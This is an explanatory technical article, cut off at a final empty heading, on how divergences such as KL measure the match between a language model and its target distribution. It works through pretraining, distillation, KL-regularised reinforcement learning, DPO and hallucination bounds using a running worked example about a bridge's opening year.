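# Training a model to match a target distribution, and how a close match can miss the intended behaviour

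## What a divergence measures

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and training adjusts the model to bring those probabilities close to a target distribution. A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Pretraining on large bodies of text minimises a divergence, as does distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores that reflect people's preferences, usually includes a divergence as a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point.

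A low divergence is good evidence that a model resembles whatever the developers compared it with, but weaker evidence that it does what they wanted. Developers take several steps to turn the behaviour they want into a distribution that a computer can compare with another, and they can lose part of what they wanted at each step.

### A model as a distribution over answers

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define a language model as a probability distribution over every finite string of such symbols. No model stores that distribution as a list. Given the text so far, the network returns a probability for each possible next token and for a special end-of-string symbol. The probability of a complete string y of n tokens is the product of these steps:

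p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y)

When the model is given a prompt, every factor also depends on that prompt. To generate an answer, software draws a token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws the end symbol. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and the model's behaviour on that prompt is the probability distribution over all possible answers.

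Suppose someone asks what year a bridge opened, and only three answers are possible: the right year, "I don't know", and a wrong year. In a collection of transcripts, people gave these answers in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which make up the target distribution p. A model trained on the transcripts gives them with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, which make up the model's distribution q.

The most common divergence in this field is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p||q) is the average, over answers drawn from p, of the logarithm of p/q. With the target in front it is the forward KL:

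KL(p||q) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.105

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A value of 0.105 nats means that, for answers drawn from the transcripts, the target's probability is about 11% higher than the model's as a geometric average (e to the power 0.105 is 1.11). The term for the right year is negative because the model gives that answer more often than people did, but the total cannot be negative. Since ln u is never more than u − 1, the average of ln(q/p) under p, which is the negative of the divergence, is at most the sum of q minus the sum of p. That difference is at most zero, and the average reaches zero only if every ratio is one.

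Reverse KL averages ln(q/p) over answers drawn from the model instead of the target, which here gives about 0.092 nats. The two directions give different values because they weight the same mismatches by different probabilities, and the choice between them matters a good deal when a model cannot reproduce its target exactly. KL is also not a distance in the geometric sense, since it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

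### The wider family, and what happens at zero

Both directions of KL are f-divergences, a class that *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) covers in full generality. Each f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0. If t is the ratio of the target's probability to the model's for a given answer, the divergence is the average of f(t) under the model. In the bridge example, the ratios are 0.75, 2 and 2, and the divergence depends on the choice of f.

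Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It also equals the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers. Here that set contains only the right year, whose probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their even mixture, (0.7, 0.225, 0.075), and averages the two KLs. Chi-squared squares the amount by which each ratio differs from one, so a few large ratios can dominate it.

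| Divergence | f(t), with t = target/model | Bridge example | Added by an answer of target probability a that the model never gives | Added by an answer of model probability b that the target never gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t ln t | 0.105 | infinite | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −ln t | 0.092 | 0 | infinite |
| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | 0.200 | a/2 | b/2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t ln(2t/(t+1)) + ln(2/(t+1))] | 0.024 | 0.35a | 0.35b |
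| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.250 | infinite | b |

Papers scale some divergences differently, which makes their figures harder to compare. Sason and Verdú omit the factor of one half from both total variation and Jensen–Shannon, which doubles them. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, keep the factor for total variation but omit it for Jensen–Shannon.

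To illustrate the last two columns of the table, suppose the model stops giving the wrong year and moves that 0.05 to "I don't know", so that its probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Forward KL jumps from 0.105 to infinity, because the transcripts contain an answer to which the model assigns zero probability. Reverse KL rises to 0.149, and total variation stays at 0.2. Sason and Verdú state more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily high KL divergence.

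The zero can also be in the target. If the target rules out the wrong year, at (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the model keeps its original 0.05, forward KL is 0.220 but reverse KL is infinite. This case is realistic because the final layer of a standard language model, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that can be small but are never exactly zero. Go and colleagues point out that such a model gives every text some probability, although the target may exclude many texts. If the target excludes any text, reverse KL is therefore infinite for every softmax model, however rarely the model produces an excluded text. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon stay finite whether the zero is in the model or the target.

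### Why a perfect match still has a loss

In pretraining nobody knows p. Developers have text that people wrote, and they compute the cross-entropy: the average of −ln q over that text, where q is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The link to forward KL takes one line of algebra. Since −ln q = −ln p + ln(p/q), averaging both sides under p gives

cross-entropy = entropy of p + KL(p||q)

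The entropy is the average of −ln p and measures how spread out the target is. In the bridge example, the entropy is 0.898 nats and the cross-entropy is 1.003, so the forward KL is their difference, 0.105. A model that copied the transcripts perfectly would still have a loss of 0.898. Because the entropy does not depend on the model, any reduction in the loss is an equal reduction in forward KL, which is why training on cross-entropy counts as matching a distribution.

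*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy of language to the many choices open to a human writer at each word. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this entropy with the loss of the best possible predictor, a floor that more data or parameters cannot lower. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the floor for natural language, even with data from the largest models of that time. They could estimate it for images of 8 by 8 pixels, each of which takes 192 tokens. The fitted floor was about 3.12 nats per token, or some 600 nats per image, and billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of it. These models are nearly perfect when judged by the divergence, although their raw loss makes them look poor. This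 reading assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that a transformer (the standard network design) of unlimited size with unlimited data could fit the distribution exactly.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a working figure of about 0.317 nats per byte for the loss floor on web text from August 2026, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte would therefore be between 0.07 and 0.14 nats per byte away from the true distribution, a factor of two that can't be resolved from the loss alone.

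Distillation is easier in this respect because the target is another model, the teacher, whose next-token probabilities are available. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) write the training loss at each position as the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL from teacher to student. Anyone with the full teacher distribution can compute the entropy and subtract it from the loss to get the KL.

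### From tokens to whole answers

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers, which can run to thousands of tokens, is the expected sum of the KL divergences between their next-token distributions at each position. This is the chain rule, and it follows from taking the logarithm of the product formula for p(y), subtracting the same expression for q, and averaging under p.

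The expectation is over prefixes drawn from the first distribution in the KL. For forward KL, these are the beginnings of texts from the target, such as human writing, and for reverse KL, they are beginnings the model wrote itself. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that training code can get this wrong. One popular implementation in effect computes a token-level KL but draws the prefixes from its second distribution, and the result is not the gradient of any sequence-level divergence, or even part of one.

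Suppose each answer about the bridge ends with one of two remarks. After the right year or "I don't know", the target and the model give the remarks the same probabilities. After a wrong year, people use each remark half the time, while the model puts 0.9 on one of them. The forward KL at that prefix is 0.511 nats. People give a wrong year with probability 0.1, so the forward KL over whole answers is 0.105 + 0.1 × 0.511, or about 0.156. The reverse KL at the prefix is 0.368, the model gives a wrong year with probability 0.05, and the total reverse KL is 0.110. Computing forward KL at each token on prefixes sampled from the model gives 0.130, which equals neither the forward nor the reverse KL over whole answers.

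Such a mixture can be deliberate. Song and Zheng treat the source of the prefixes and the divergence at each prefix as separate settings, and some distillation methods use forward KL on text the student has written. The resulting number is misleading only when someone takes it to describe whole answers under the target.

An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token looks negligible, but it adds up to 2 nats over a 2,000-token answer.

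The divergence can't be computed by summing over all possible strings, because there are infinitely many. Amini and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to sample strings from the first distribution and average the log-ratio. With a small sample, this estimate can be negative even though the divergence cannot. In the bridge example, considering only the answers themselves, each draw of the right year contributes −0.288, and three draws will all be the right year about 22% of the time. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly at every prefix of each sampled string. This estimate has the same expected value as the usual one, and its variance is never higher.

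### Intended behaviour, target and stand-in

All of these calculations take the target as given. Suppose the developers of the bridge model want it to give the right year or admit that it does not know, and never to give a wrong year. This is the intended behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down as probabilities. The target distribution, by contrast, is the distribution that minimises the training objective. Here it is the transcripts' (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with a wrong year one time in ten. The imperfect model gives a wrong year one time in twenty, so further training that brought the divergence down to zero would double its error rate.

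Go and colleagues separate constructing a target distribution from approximating it. In one example, they construct a target for a model that should not curse by taking a pretrained model's probabilities, setting them to zero for every text that contains a curse word, and rescaling the rest to sum to one. Of all the distributions that exclude curse words, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. They describe a target as expressing an ideal notion of a language model, which seems too generous here if the developers wanted civil conversation. The target still allows insults that contain no curse words, and the rescaling makes them slightly more likely than before.

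Often the target is also unavailable during training. Developers cannot ask all human writers how probable they find the next token, and people cannot score every output of a model as it learns. Developers then use a stand-in, which is a learned model or an estimate. It might be a teacher trained on expert answers, or a reward model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The loss is then lowest at the stand-in. If the developers of the bridge model estimated the target from ten transcripts, there would be a 35% chance that none contained a wrong year, and a 26% chance that two or more did. A model could match either estimate exactly and still miss the target. Song and Zheng similarly caution that the trust region in one distillation method measures how far student and teacher agree, not whether the teacher is correct.

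A developer who has reached a low loss therefore still has to check whether the target is the right one and whether the stand-in is faithful to it. The remaining divergence also needs checking, since a small total can include large differences on rare outputs. Every measurement averages over some set of prompts and prefixes, and people may use the model on others. Two models can also agree on every output so far and still compute those outputs in different ways, which a divergence does not measure because it compares only the probabilities of outputs.

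## Training methods that match a distribution

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They may adjust it further with a teacher model, with scores, or with people's preferences between answers. These methods differ in the target distribution, the direction of the divergence, and whether the divergence is measured on text from people, a teacher or the model itself.

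### Learning from existing text

Pretraining minimises forward KL to the process that produced the text, meaning all the people and programs whose writing was collected, in proportion to how much of it was collected. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe supervised training as minimising the divergence from the empirical distribution, in which each text's probability is its share of the training set. The training set therefore stands in for the process. If it contains the question about the bridge only once, with the answer "I don't know", a model minimises the loss on that example by giving this answer with certainty, although people in general give it 30% of the time. Fitting many similar questions with the same parameters limits this effect, and developers check for it by measuring the loss on text kept out of training.

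Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a smaller set of answers that people wrote or selected. Its target is the distribution of those answers, so developers can change the target by changing the selection. If they delete every transcript with a wrong year, the target moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.667, 0.333, 0). This is the simplest way to bring a target closer to the intended behaviour, but developers can remove only the wrong answers they recognise.

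### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, the target is the teacher model, and developers can train on hard or soft labels from it. A hard label is a token or a whole answer that the teacher produced. Training on hard labels works like supervised fine-tuning and needs only the teacher's text. A soft label is the teacher's full distribution over the next token. For the bridge question, a soft label gives all three probabilities, while a hard label is a single draw from them.

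With enough samples, training on either kind of label amounts to minimising the forward KL from teacher to student, provided that the hard labels are sampled fairly from the teacher. If the developers instead keep only the teacher's most probable answer to each prompt, the target for the bridge question becomes the right year with probability 1, and a student that matched it perfectly would never say "I don't know".

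Developers often compute soft labels with a temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At temperature 2, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives unlikely answers more weight in the loss. If teacher and student use the same temperature, the loss is still lowest when their original distributions match. If the developers flatten only the teacher's distribution, the student learns the flattened version.

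In all of these variants, the student can learn entirely from text it did not write, but in use it has to continue from its own words. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that makes a mistake halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution never contained that mistake, so it does not show how to continue from it. They also cite a worst-case result from earlier work on imitation learning, in which a learner with a small error rate ε in the situations an expert encounters can accumulate extra loss of order εT² over T steps. This is because one early mistake can put the learner in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. Doubling the length of an answer can then quadruple the worst-case loss. Querying the expert in the situations the learner reaches makes this loss grow more slowly with length, as long as the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and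 the learner keeps its error low in those situations.

On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and let the current student write an answer, sampling one token at a time.
2. Run the teacher over the student's answer, without letting it write anything, and record its next-token distribution at every prefix.
3. At each prefix, compute a divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's.
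4. Average over the prefixes and prompts, and adjust the student's parameters to lower that average.
5. Repeat with the updated student and fresh answers, since older answers may no longer reach the places where the current student goes wrong.

Two early methods, GKD and MiniLLM, implement these steps differently. GKD lets developers choose the divergence in step 3 and mix the student's answers with answers from a fixed collection. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole answers, so its update must also account for how each token changes later prefixes.

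Step 2 can use fewer resources by recording only the probability that the teacher gives to the token the student wrote. The update then raises or lowers that token's probability according to a coefficient, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the teacher matches the transcripts and the student gives the three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The coefficient for "I don't know" is ln(0.3/0.15), or 0.693, so the update makes that answer more likely, while the coefficient for the right year is −0.288, which makes it less likely. The average coefficient over the student's answers is −0.092, the negative of the reverse KL.

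A negative coefficient marks an answer as wrong but doesn't indicate a better one. Song and Zheng explain that such an update raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. A student that almost never outputs "I don't know" would therefore learn little about that answer from penalties on the wrong years it gives. Using the teacher's full distribution corrects this but takes more computation.

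The teacher can be a copy of the student instead of a larger model. In on-policy self-distillation, developers show the copy a worked solution or some feedback, and train the student, which doesn't see that information, to match the copy's output distribution. The target's value depends on how well the model uses the extra information.

Song and Zheng's representative studies of on-policy distillation include two recent model families, Qwen3 (listed under initialisation and retention) and DeepSeek-V4 (listed under systems and the resources needed to score text with a teacher). The listing does not show how much of either family's training used the method.

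### Rewards with a penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires no teacher or example answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's judgments of which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. These judgments can train the reward model that supplies the scores.

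If reward is the only objective, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over several answers if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that it is a fault even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one text. They say a full distribution is useful even for factual questions, where a user may need only one correct answer, because it lets the model express how uncertain it is.

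KL-regularised reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability and r(y) for the reward. The objective to maximise is

J = E[r(y)] − β KL(π||π₀)

where the average is over answers drawn from π, and β sets the price of drifting. Writing the KL out as an average gives

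J = −β E[ln(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with a high reward and down for answers with a low one. These products do not sum to one, so let Z be their sum and define the target π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting Zπ\* into the denominator gives

J = β ln Z − β KL(π||π\*)

Z depends on the reference model and the reward but not on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to π\*, the reward-tilted target. Korbak and colleagues derive this result with β set to 1 and note that the reward can absorb other values. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for a general β.

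Suppose the reference model matches the bridge transcripts exactly, the reward is 1 for the right year, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong year, and β is 1. Then Z is 1.968, and the tilted target gives probability 0.829 to the right year, 0.152 to "I don't know" and 0.019 to a wrong year.

| Model | Expected reward | KL to reference | Objective J | Reverse KL to tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
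| Reference model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.177 |
| Always the right year | 1.000 | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.188 |
| Tilted target | 0.810 | 0.133 | 0.677 | 0 |

In every row the last two columns add up to 0.677, which is ln Z. The developers would most like a model that always gives the right year, but such a model scores slightly worse on this objective than the unmodified reference model. Lowering β to 0.5 moves the target to (0.934, 0.063, 0.003). The probability of a wrong year shrinks as β falls, but it stays above zero for any positive β and finite reward.

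Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted target as the result of Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs on new evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed one, so the reward must never be positive. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example meets this condition without changing the target, and the likelihoods become 1, 0.368 and 0.135. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Halving β squares the likelihood, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

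They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that KL minimisation must account for the success, because it works well without reinforcement learning, whereas reward maximisation without it leads to collapse. The objective is the same under either description, though, so the change of name alone does not improve a model. Their account is more useful for separating the construction of a target from its approximation, as in the earlier curse-word example. They admit that it does not explain some experimental regularities and gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

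The identity describes the optimum, and training may stop well before it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training approaches the Bayesian reading as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the KL reaches a set threshold. A model that stops early can still be close to a tilted target if its expected reward is near the highest possible at its KL from the reference model. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under a fixed limit on this KL, a unique distribution has the highest expected reward. It has the tilted form, with 1/β chosen so that its KL equals the limit. The paper also proves that if a model stays within the limit and its expected reward is at most ε below the maximum, its reverse KL to that optimum is at most ε/β.

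This result also applies to methods that involve no training, such as best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. For the bridge question, best-of-two gives (0.84, 0.15, 0.01), with an expected reward of 0.830 at a KL of 0.156 from the reference. The highest expected reward possible at that KL is about 0.831, so best-of-two lies within about 0.0015 nats of a tilted target. Yang and colleagues prove a general version for long sequences, but they make the strong assumptions that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens.

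### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model towards the same tilted target without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start by solving the formula for the target for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is a sum over all possible answers, too expensive to compute for real text. DPO avoids it by using comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. The predicted preference then depends only on probabilities that the two language models can supply. With y₊ for the answer a person preferred and y₋ for the other, the loss is the average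 of

−ln σ(β ln(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − β ln(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)))

In the bridge example with β = 1, the right year has a reward one unit above "I don't know", so people should prefer it σ(1), or 73%, of the time. The tilted target gives the same figure, because ln(0.829/0.6) − ln(0.152/0.3) is 1, up to rounding. At the start of training, when the model still equals the reference, both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, with a larger step when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

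The fitted reward function may differ from a person's by any amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this does not matter, because both functions produce the same preferences and the same tilted target. In their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as effective as existing methods, including reinforcement learning with the common algorithm PPO.

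DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning have the same optimum but minimise different divergences. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL over answers the model generates during training. The DPO loss is a cross-entropy over recorded choices, so it minimises forward KL from people's choices to the choices the model implies. Rafailov and colleagues would ideally sample both answers in each pair from the reference model, but they note that developers often prefer to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated those answers is unavailable, the researchers first fit a reference model to the preferred answers.

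The effect of β also depends on disagreement in the data. If every rater prefers the right year to a wrong one, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the probability of the wrong year approaches zero, however large β is. This happens because no finite difference in reward makes the predicted preference exactly 100%. With a finite reward, the penalty would keep the model close to its reference, but here it no longer sets a stopping point.

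### Targets set by constraints

Some aims apply to a model's output as a whole, such as making half of its generated biographies about women. Distributional control, the approach of *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), turns such an aim into an explicit target. Some of the paper's experiments required half of the biographies to be about women and all of them to concern a field such as art or science.

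The target multiplies the pretrained model's probability for each text by exp(λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Each φ is a feature of the text, such as 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and the λs are chosen to give each feature its required average. Suppose that 10% of the pretrained model's biographies are about women and the target requires 50%. Then λ is ln 9, which multiplies the weight of biographies of women by nine. After rescaling, they are 5 times as likely as before and the others are 0.556 times as likely. Like the target without curse words, this one stays as close in KL to the pretrained model as its constraint allows.

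The formula has the same form as the reward-tilted target, with λφ in place of r/β. But the developer fixes the share and solves for λ, instead of fixing a reward and accepting whatever share results.

The target has a formula but no sampler, so the developer still has to train a model to approximate it. Go and colleagues do this with f-DPG, an algorithm that works with any f-divergence. They write the divergence as the sum over texts of p(x) f(π(x)/p(x)), where p is the target, so the ratio is the other way up from the t in the earlier table of divergences. Differentiating each term with respect to the model's parameters cancels the p(x), and replacing ∇π with π∇ln π turns the sum into an average over the model's own texts:

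∇D = E[f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇ln π(x)], with x drawn from π

This is the standard formula for reinforcement learning with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward. The algorithm follows from it:

1. Start from the pretrained model, and sample a text x from the current model.
2. Compute the target's weight for x before rescaling and divide it by π(x). The running average of these quotients estimates Z.
3. Divide the weight by the estimate of Z to get p(x).
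4. Compute the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)), and subtract a typical value of it to reduce noise.
5. Raise the log-probability of x if the result is positive and lower it if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Repeat with a new text.

The last step of the published pseudocode has the opposite sign, which would increase the divergence, but the direction is clear from the theorem.

For forward KL, the pseudo-reward is p/π, which corrects for drawing the texts from the model instead of the target. At the start of the biography example, it is 5 for a woman's biography and 0.556 for any other, with an average of 1. For reverse KL, it is ln(p/π) up to a constant. For total variation, it is one half if the model gives the text too little probability and minus one half if it gives too much. A fixed reward for writing about women, with no penalty, would push their share towards 100%. Under forward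 or reverse KL, the pseudo-reward for a woman's biography falls to the average as the share approaches half, and the updates cancel out. With reverse KL and the reward-tilted target, the formula becomes the usual gradient for KL-regularised reinforcement learning, up to the factor β.

An explicit target makes it easy to see whether training fell short. In one experiment, Go and colleagues used a classifier that scores how favourably a text portrays a religious group, and set the target for texts about Muslims to the average score for texts about Christians. The ratio between the groups' scores rose from 0.677 to 0.801 on average, against a target of 1. However, the target itself may not express the intention. In their biography experiment, they counted a text as being about a woman if it had more female than male pronouns. Training to that target changes how often such texts appear, but not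 how likely they are relative to one another, so any stereotypes in them remain.

### Separating good answers from bad ones

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang et al., NeurIPS 2025) analyses preference-training methods that learn from an aligned distribution of preferred or safe answers and an unaligned distribution of less preferred or harmful ones. It shows that the lowest possible value of several training losses depends on the divergence between these two distributions.

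Their argument uses a formula that expresses a divergence as the best result of a scoring contest. For KL it is

KL(P||Q) = the highest value of E_P[T] − ln E_Q[exp(T)], over all scoring functions T

A good scoring function T gives high scores to samples from P and low scores to samples from Q, and the best T is ln(P/Q) plus any constant. Haldar and colleagues use DPO's implied reward, β ln(π/π₀), as T. Training the model to minimise the negative of the expression gives a new method, the KL divergence optimiser (KLDO), whose lowest possible loss is −KL(aligned||unaligned). They find that two existing methods, KTO and BCO, correspond in the same way to total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, respectively. They also bound DPO's loss using total variation, but find no closed form for the quantity DPO estimates.

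Training adjusts the model until its implied reward separates aligned from unaligned answers as well as possible. The divergence between the two sets depends only on the data, so training does not change it. For KLDO and BCO, the trained model's distribution is the reference model's distribution multiplied by (aligned/unaligned)^(1/β) and rescaled, so it generally does not match the aligned distribution.

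Suppose that aligned answers to the bridge question have proportions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), unaligned answers have proportions (0.25, 0.1, 0.65), and the reference is again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The ratios of aligned to unaligned are 2, 4 and 0.154. With β = 1, the best model under KLDO is about (0.497, 0.497, 0.006). It gives a wrong year in 0.6% of cases, and the forward KL from the aligned distribution to the model is 0.192 nats. A model that matched the aligned answers would have a forward KL of zero, but would give a wrong year in 10% of cases. Separation does better here because the unaligned data show what to avoid. The resulting model therefore also depends on which unaligned answers the developers collected.

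An objective that matches a distribution reaches its end point when the divergence is zero, but one that separates aligned from unaligned answers, such as KLDO, may have no end point. If an answer appears only in the unaligned set, KLDO can keep lowering its loss by pushing that answer's probability towards zero. If the two sets do not overlap at all, the KL divergence between them is infinite and the loss has no minimum.

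Haldar and colleagues tested this view on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how far apart safe and harmful prompts lay in each model's internal representations, and how often adversarial prompts drew an undesired response. On Mistral-7B, these attacks succeeded 87.7% of the time after DPO, 40.4% after KTO, 3.1% after BCO and 1.9% after KLDO. The order varied between models. Attacks succeeded less often after BCO than after KLDO on three of the five, and less often after DPO than after KLDO on the smallest Llama model. Across all configurations, greater separation correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.44), but a second measure of clustering was not significantly related to attack success.

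The choice of data had a more consistent effect, though they tested it on only one model. The unaligned answer to a safe prompt was a refusal in one version of the data and a helpful but less preferred answer in the other. Using refusals reduced successful attacks by 30% to 59%, depending on the method. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends divergence estimation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is correct, provides the score. It reports gains over the standard method GRPO on mathematical reasoning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

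In the table below, "reference × …" means the reference model's probabilities multiplied by the factor shown and rescaled to sum to one.

| Method | Target | Divergence | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The process that produced the text, with the training set as stand-in | Forward KL | Existing text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The distribution of the selected answers | Forward KL | Demonstrations |
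| Distillation, hard labels | The teacher, if the answers are fair samples | Forward KL | The teacher |
| Distillation, soft labels | The teacher's next-token distributions | Usually forward KL at each token | Existing text or the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's next-token distributions | Any, often reverse KL | The student |
| KL-regularised reinforcement learning | Reference × exp(r/β) | Reverse KL | The model in training |
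| DPO | Reference × exp(r/β), with r implied by preferences | Forward KL over choices between answers | Recorded pairs, ideally from the reference model |
| Distributional control with f-DPG | Pretrained model reweighted to meet constraints | Any f-divergence | The model in training |
| KLDO | Reference × (aligned/unaligned)^(1/β), as a result of separation | Estimates KL(aligned\|\|unaligned) | Labelled aligned and unaligned answers |

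## Targets that already contain the unwanted behaviour

A model can match its target distribution exactly and still behave in ways its developers do not want. If a bridge model's transcripts contain wrong years, a model that matched them perfectly would give wrong years too. Neither more training nor a different divergence would fix this, so the developers have to change the target.

A target distribution built from data can assign probability to false statements, including ones that nobody ever wrote. If the target is built from rewards instead, it can put nearly all of its probability on one good answer when there are several.

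### False statements that the data does not contain

Some of a model's false statements repeat misconceptions in the human text it was trained to match. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was an early test of how much models mimic human falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which later training made models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often.

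Models also make false statements that they did not copy from their training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations, and cleaning the training data would not remove them.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model can be expected to produce such statements even if every document it learned from is true. Their argument rests on five premises:

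1. Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic and other matters that follow rules do not count.
2. The source of the text states only true factoids, and the n training documents are independent draws from it.
3. Far more of the plausible factoids are false than true.
4. The training data gives no hint about which unseen factoids are true. All of them are equally likely to be, and all have the same expected probability of appearing in new text.
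5. The model is calibrated. If we sort factoids into groups to which the model gives similar probabilities, the model's total for each group equals the share of the source's text that states a factoid from that group.

The argument starts with facts missing from the training data. The probability that a new document states such a fact is roughly the fraction of training documents whose fact appears exactly once in the data, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 200,000 of a million training documents each state a fact found in no other, about 20% of new documents will state a fact missing from the training data.

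A calibrated model has to account for that 20%. It cannot pick out the unseen facts, so any group of factoids large enough to catch them also contains a great many false ones. Calibration spreads the group's probability evenly over its members, and so nearly all of it lands on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with probability at least 99% over training sets:

rate of false factoids ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

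Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and a distribution that gives each group the same total probability as the source does, spread evenly within the group. Suppose the training data has a million documents, 20% of which contain a factoid that appears only once, and there are a million false factoids for each true one. A perfectly calibrated model then produces false factoids at least 19.3% of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.05, the bound falls to 14.3%.

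The source contains no false statements, so a model that matched it exactly would produce none and would also be perfectly calibrated. Falsehoods arise because nobody can identify the source from a finite sample. Many sources p are consistent with the same training data, and the best a developer can do is minimise the forward KL averaged over them. That average depends on the model q only through −Σ E[p(y)] ln q(y), which is lowest when q(y) equals E[p(y)], the average of the possible sources. For someone whose birthday the data never mentions, each possible source puts all its probability on one date, while their average gives 1/365 to every date. This average is the effective target of pretraining, and it contains the unwanted behaviour although no possible source does.

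Kalai and Vempala's bound applies separately to each type of fact. They suppose that half of all posts about somebody's lunch state a fact found nowhere else. A calibrated model would then invent about half of its statements about lunches. But most article titles appear in many places, such as CVs, indexes and the references of later papers, so the argument gives no reason to expect invented citations, a well-known failure of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of that failure.

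### Producing valid answers and recognising them

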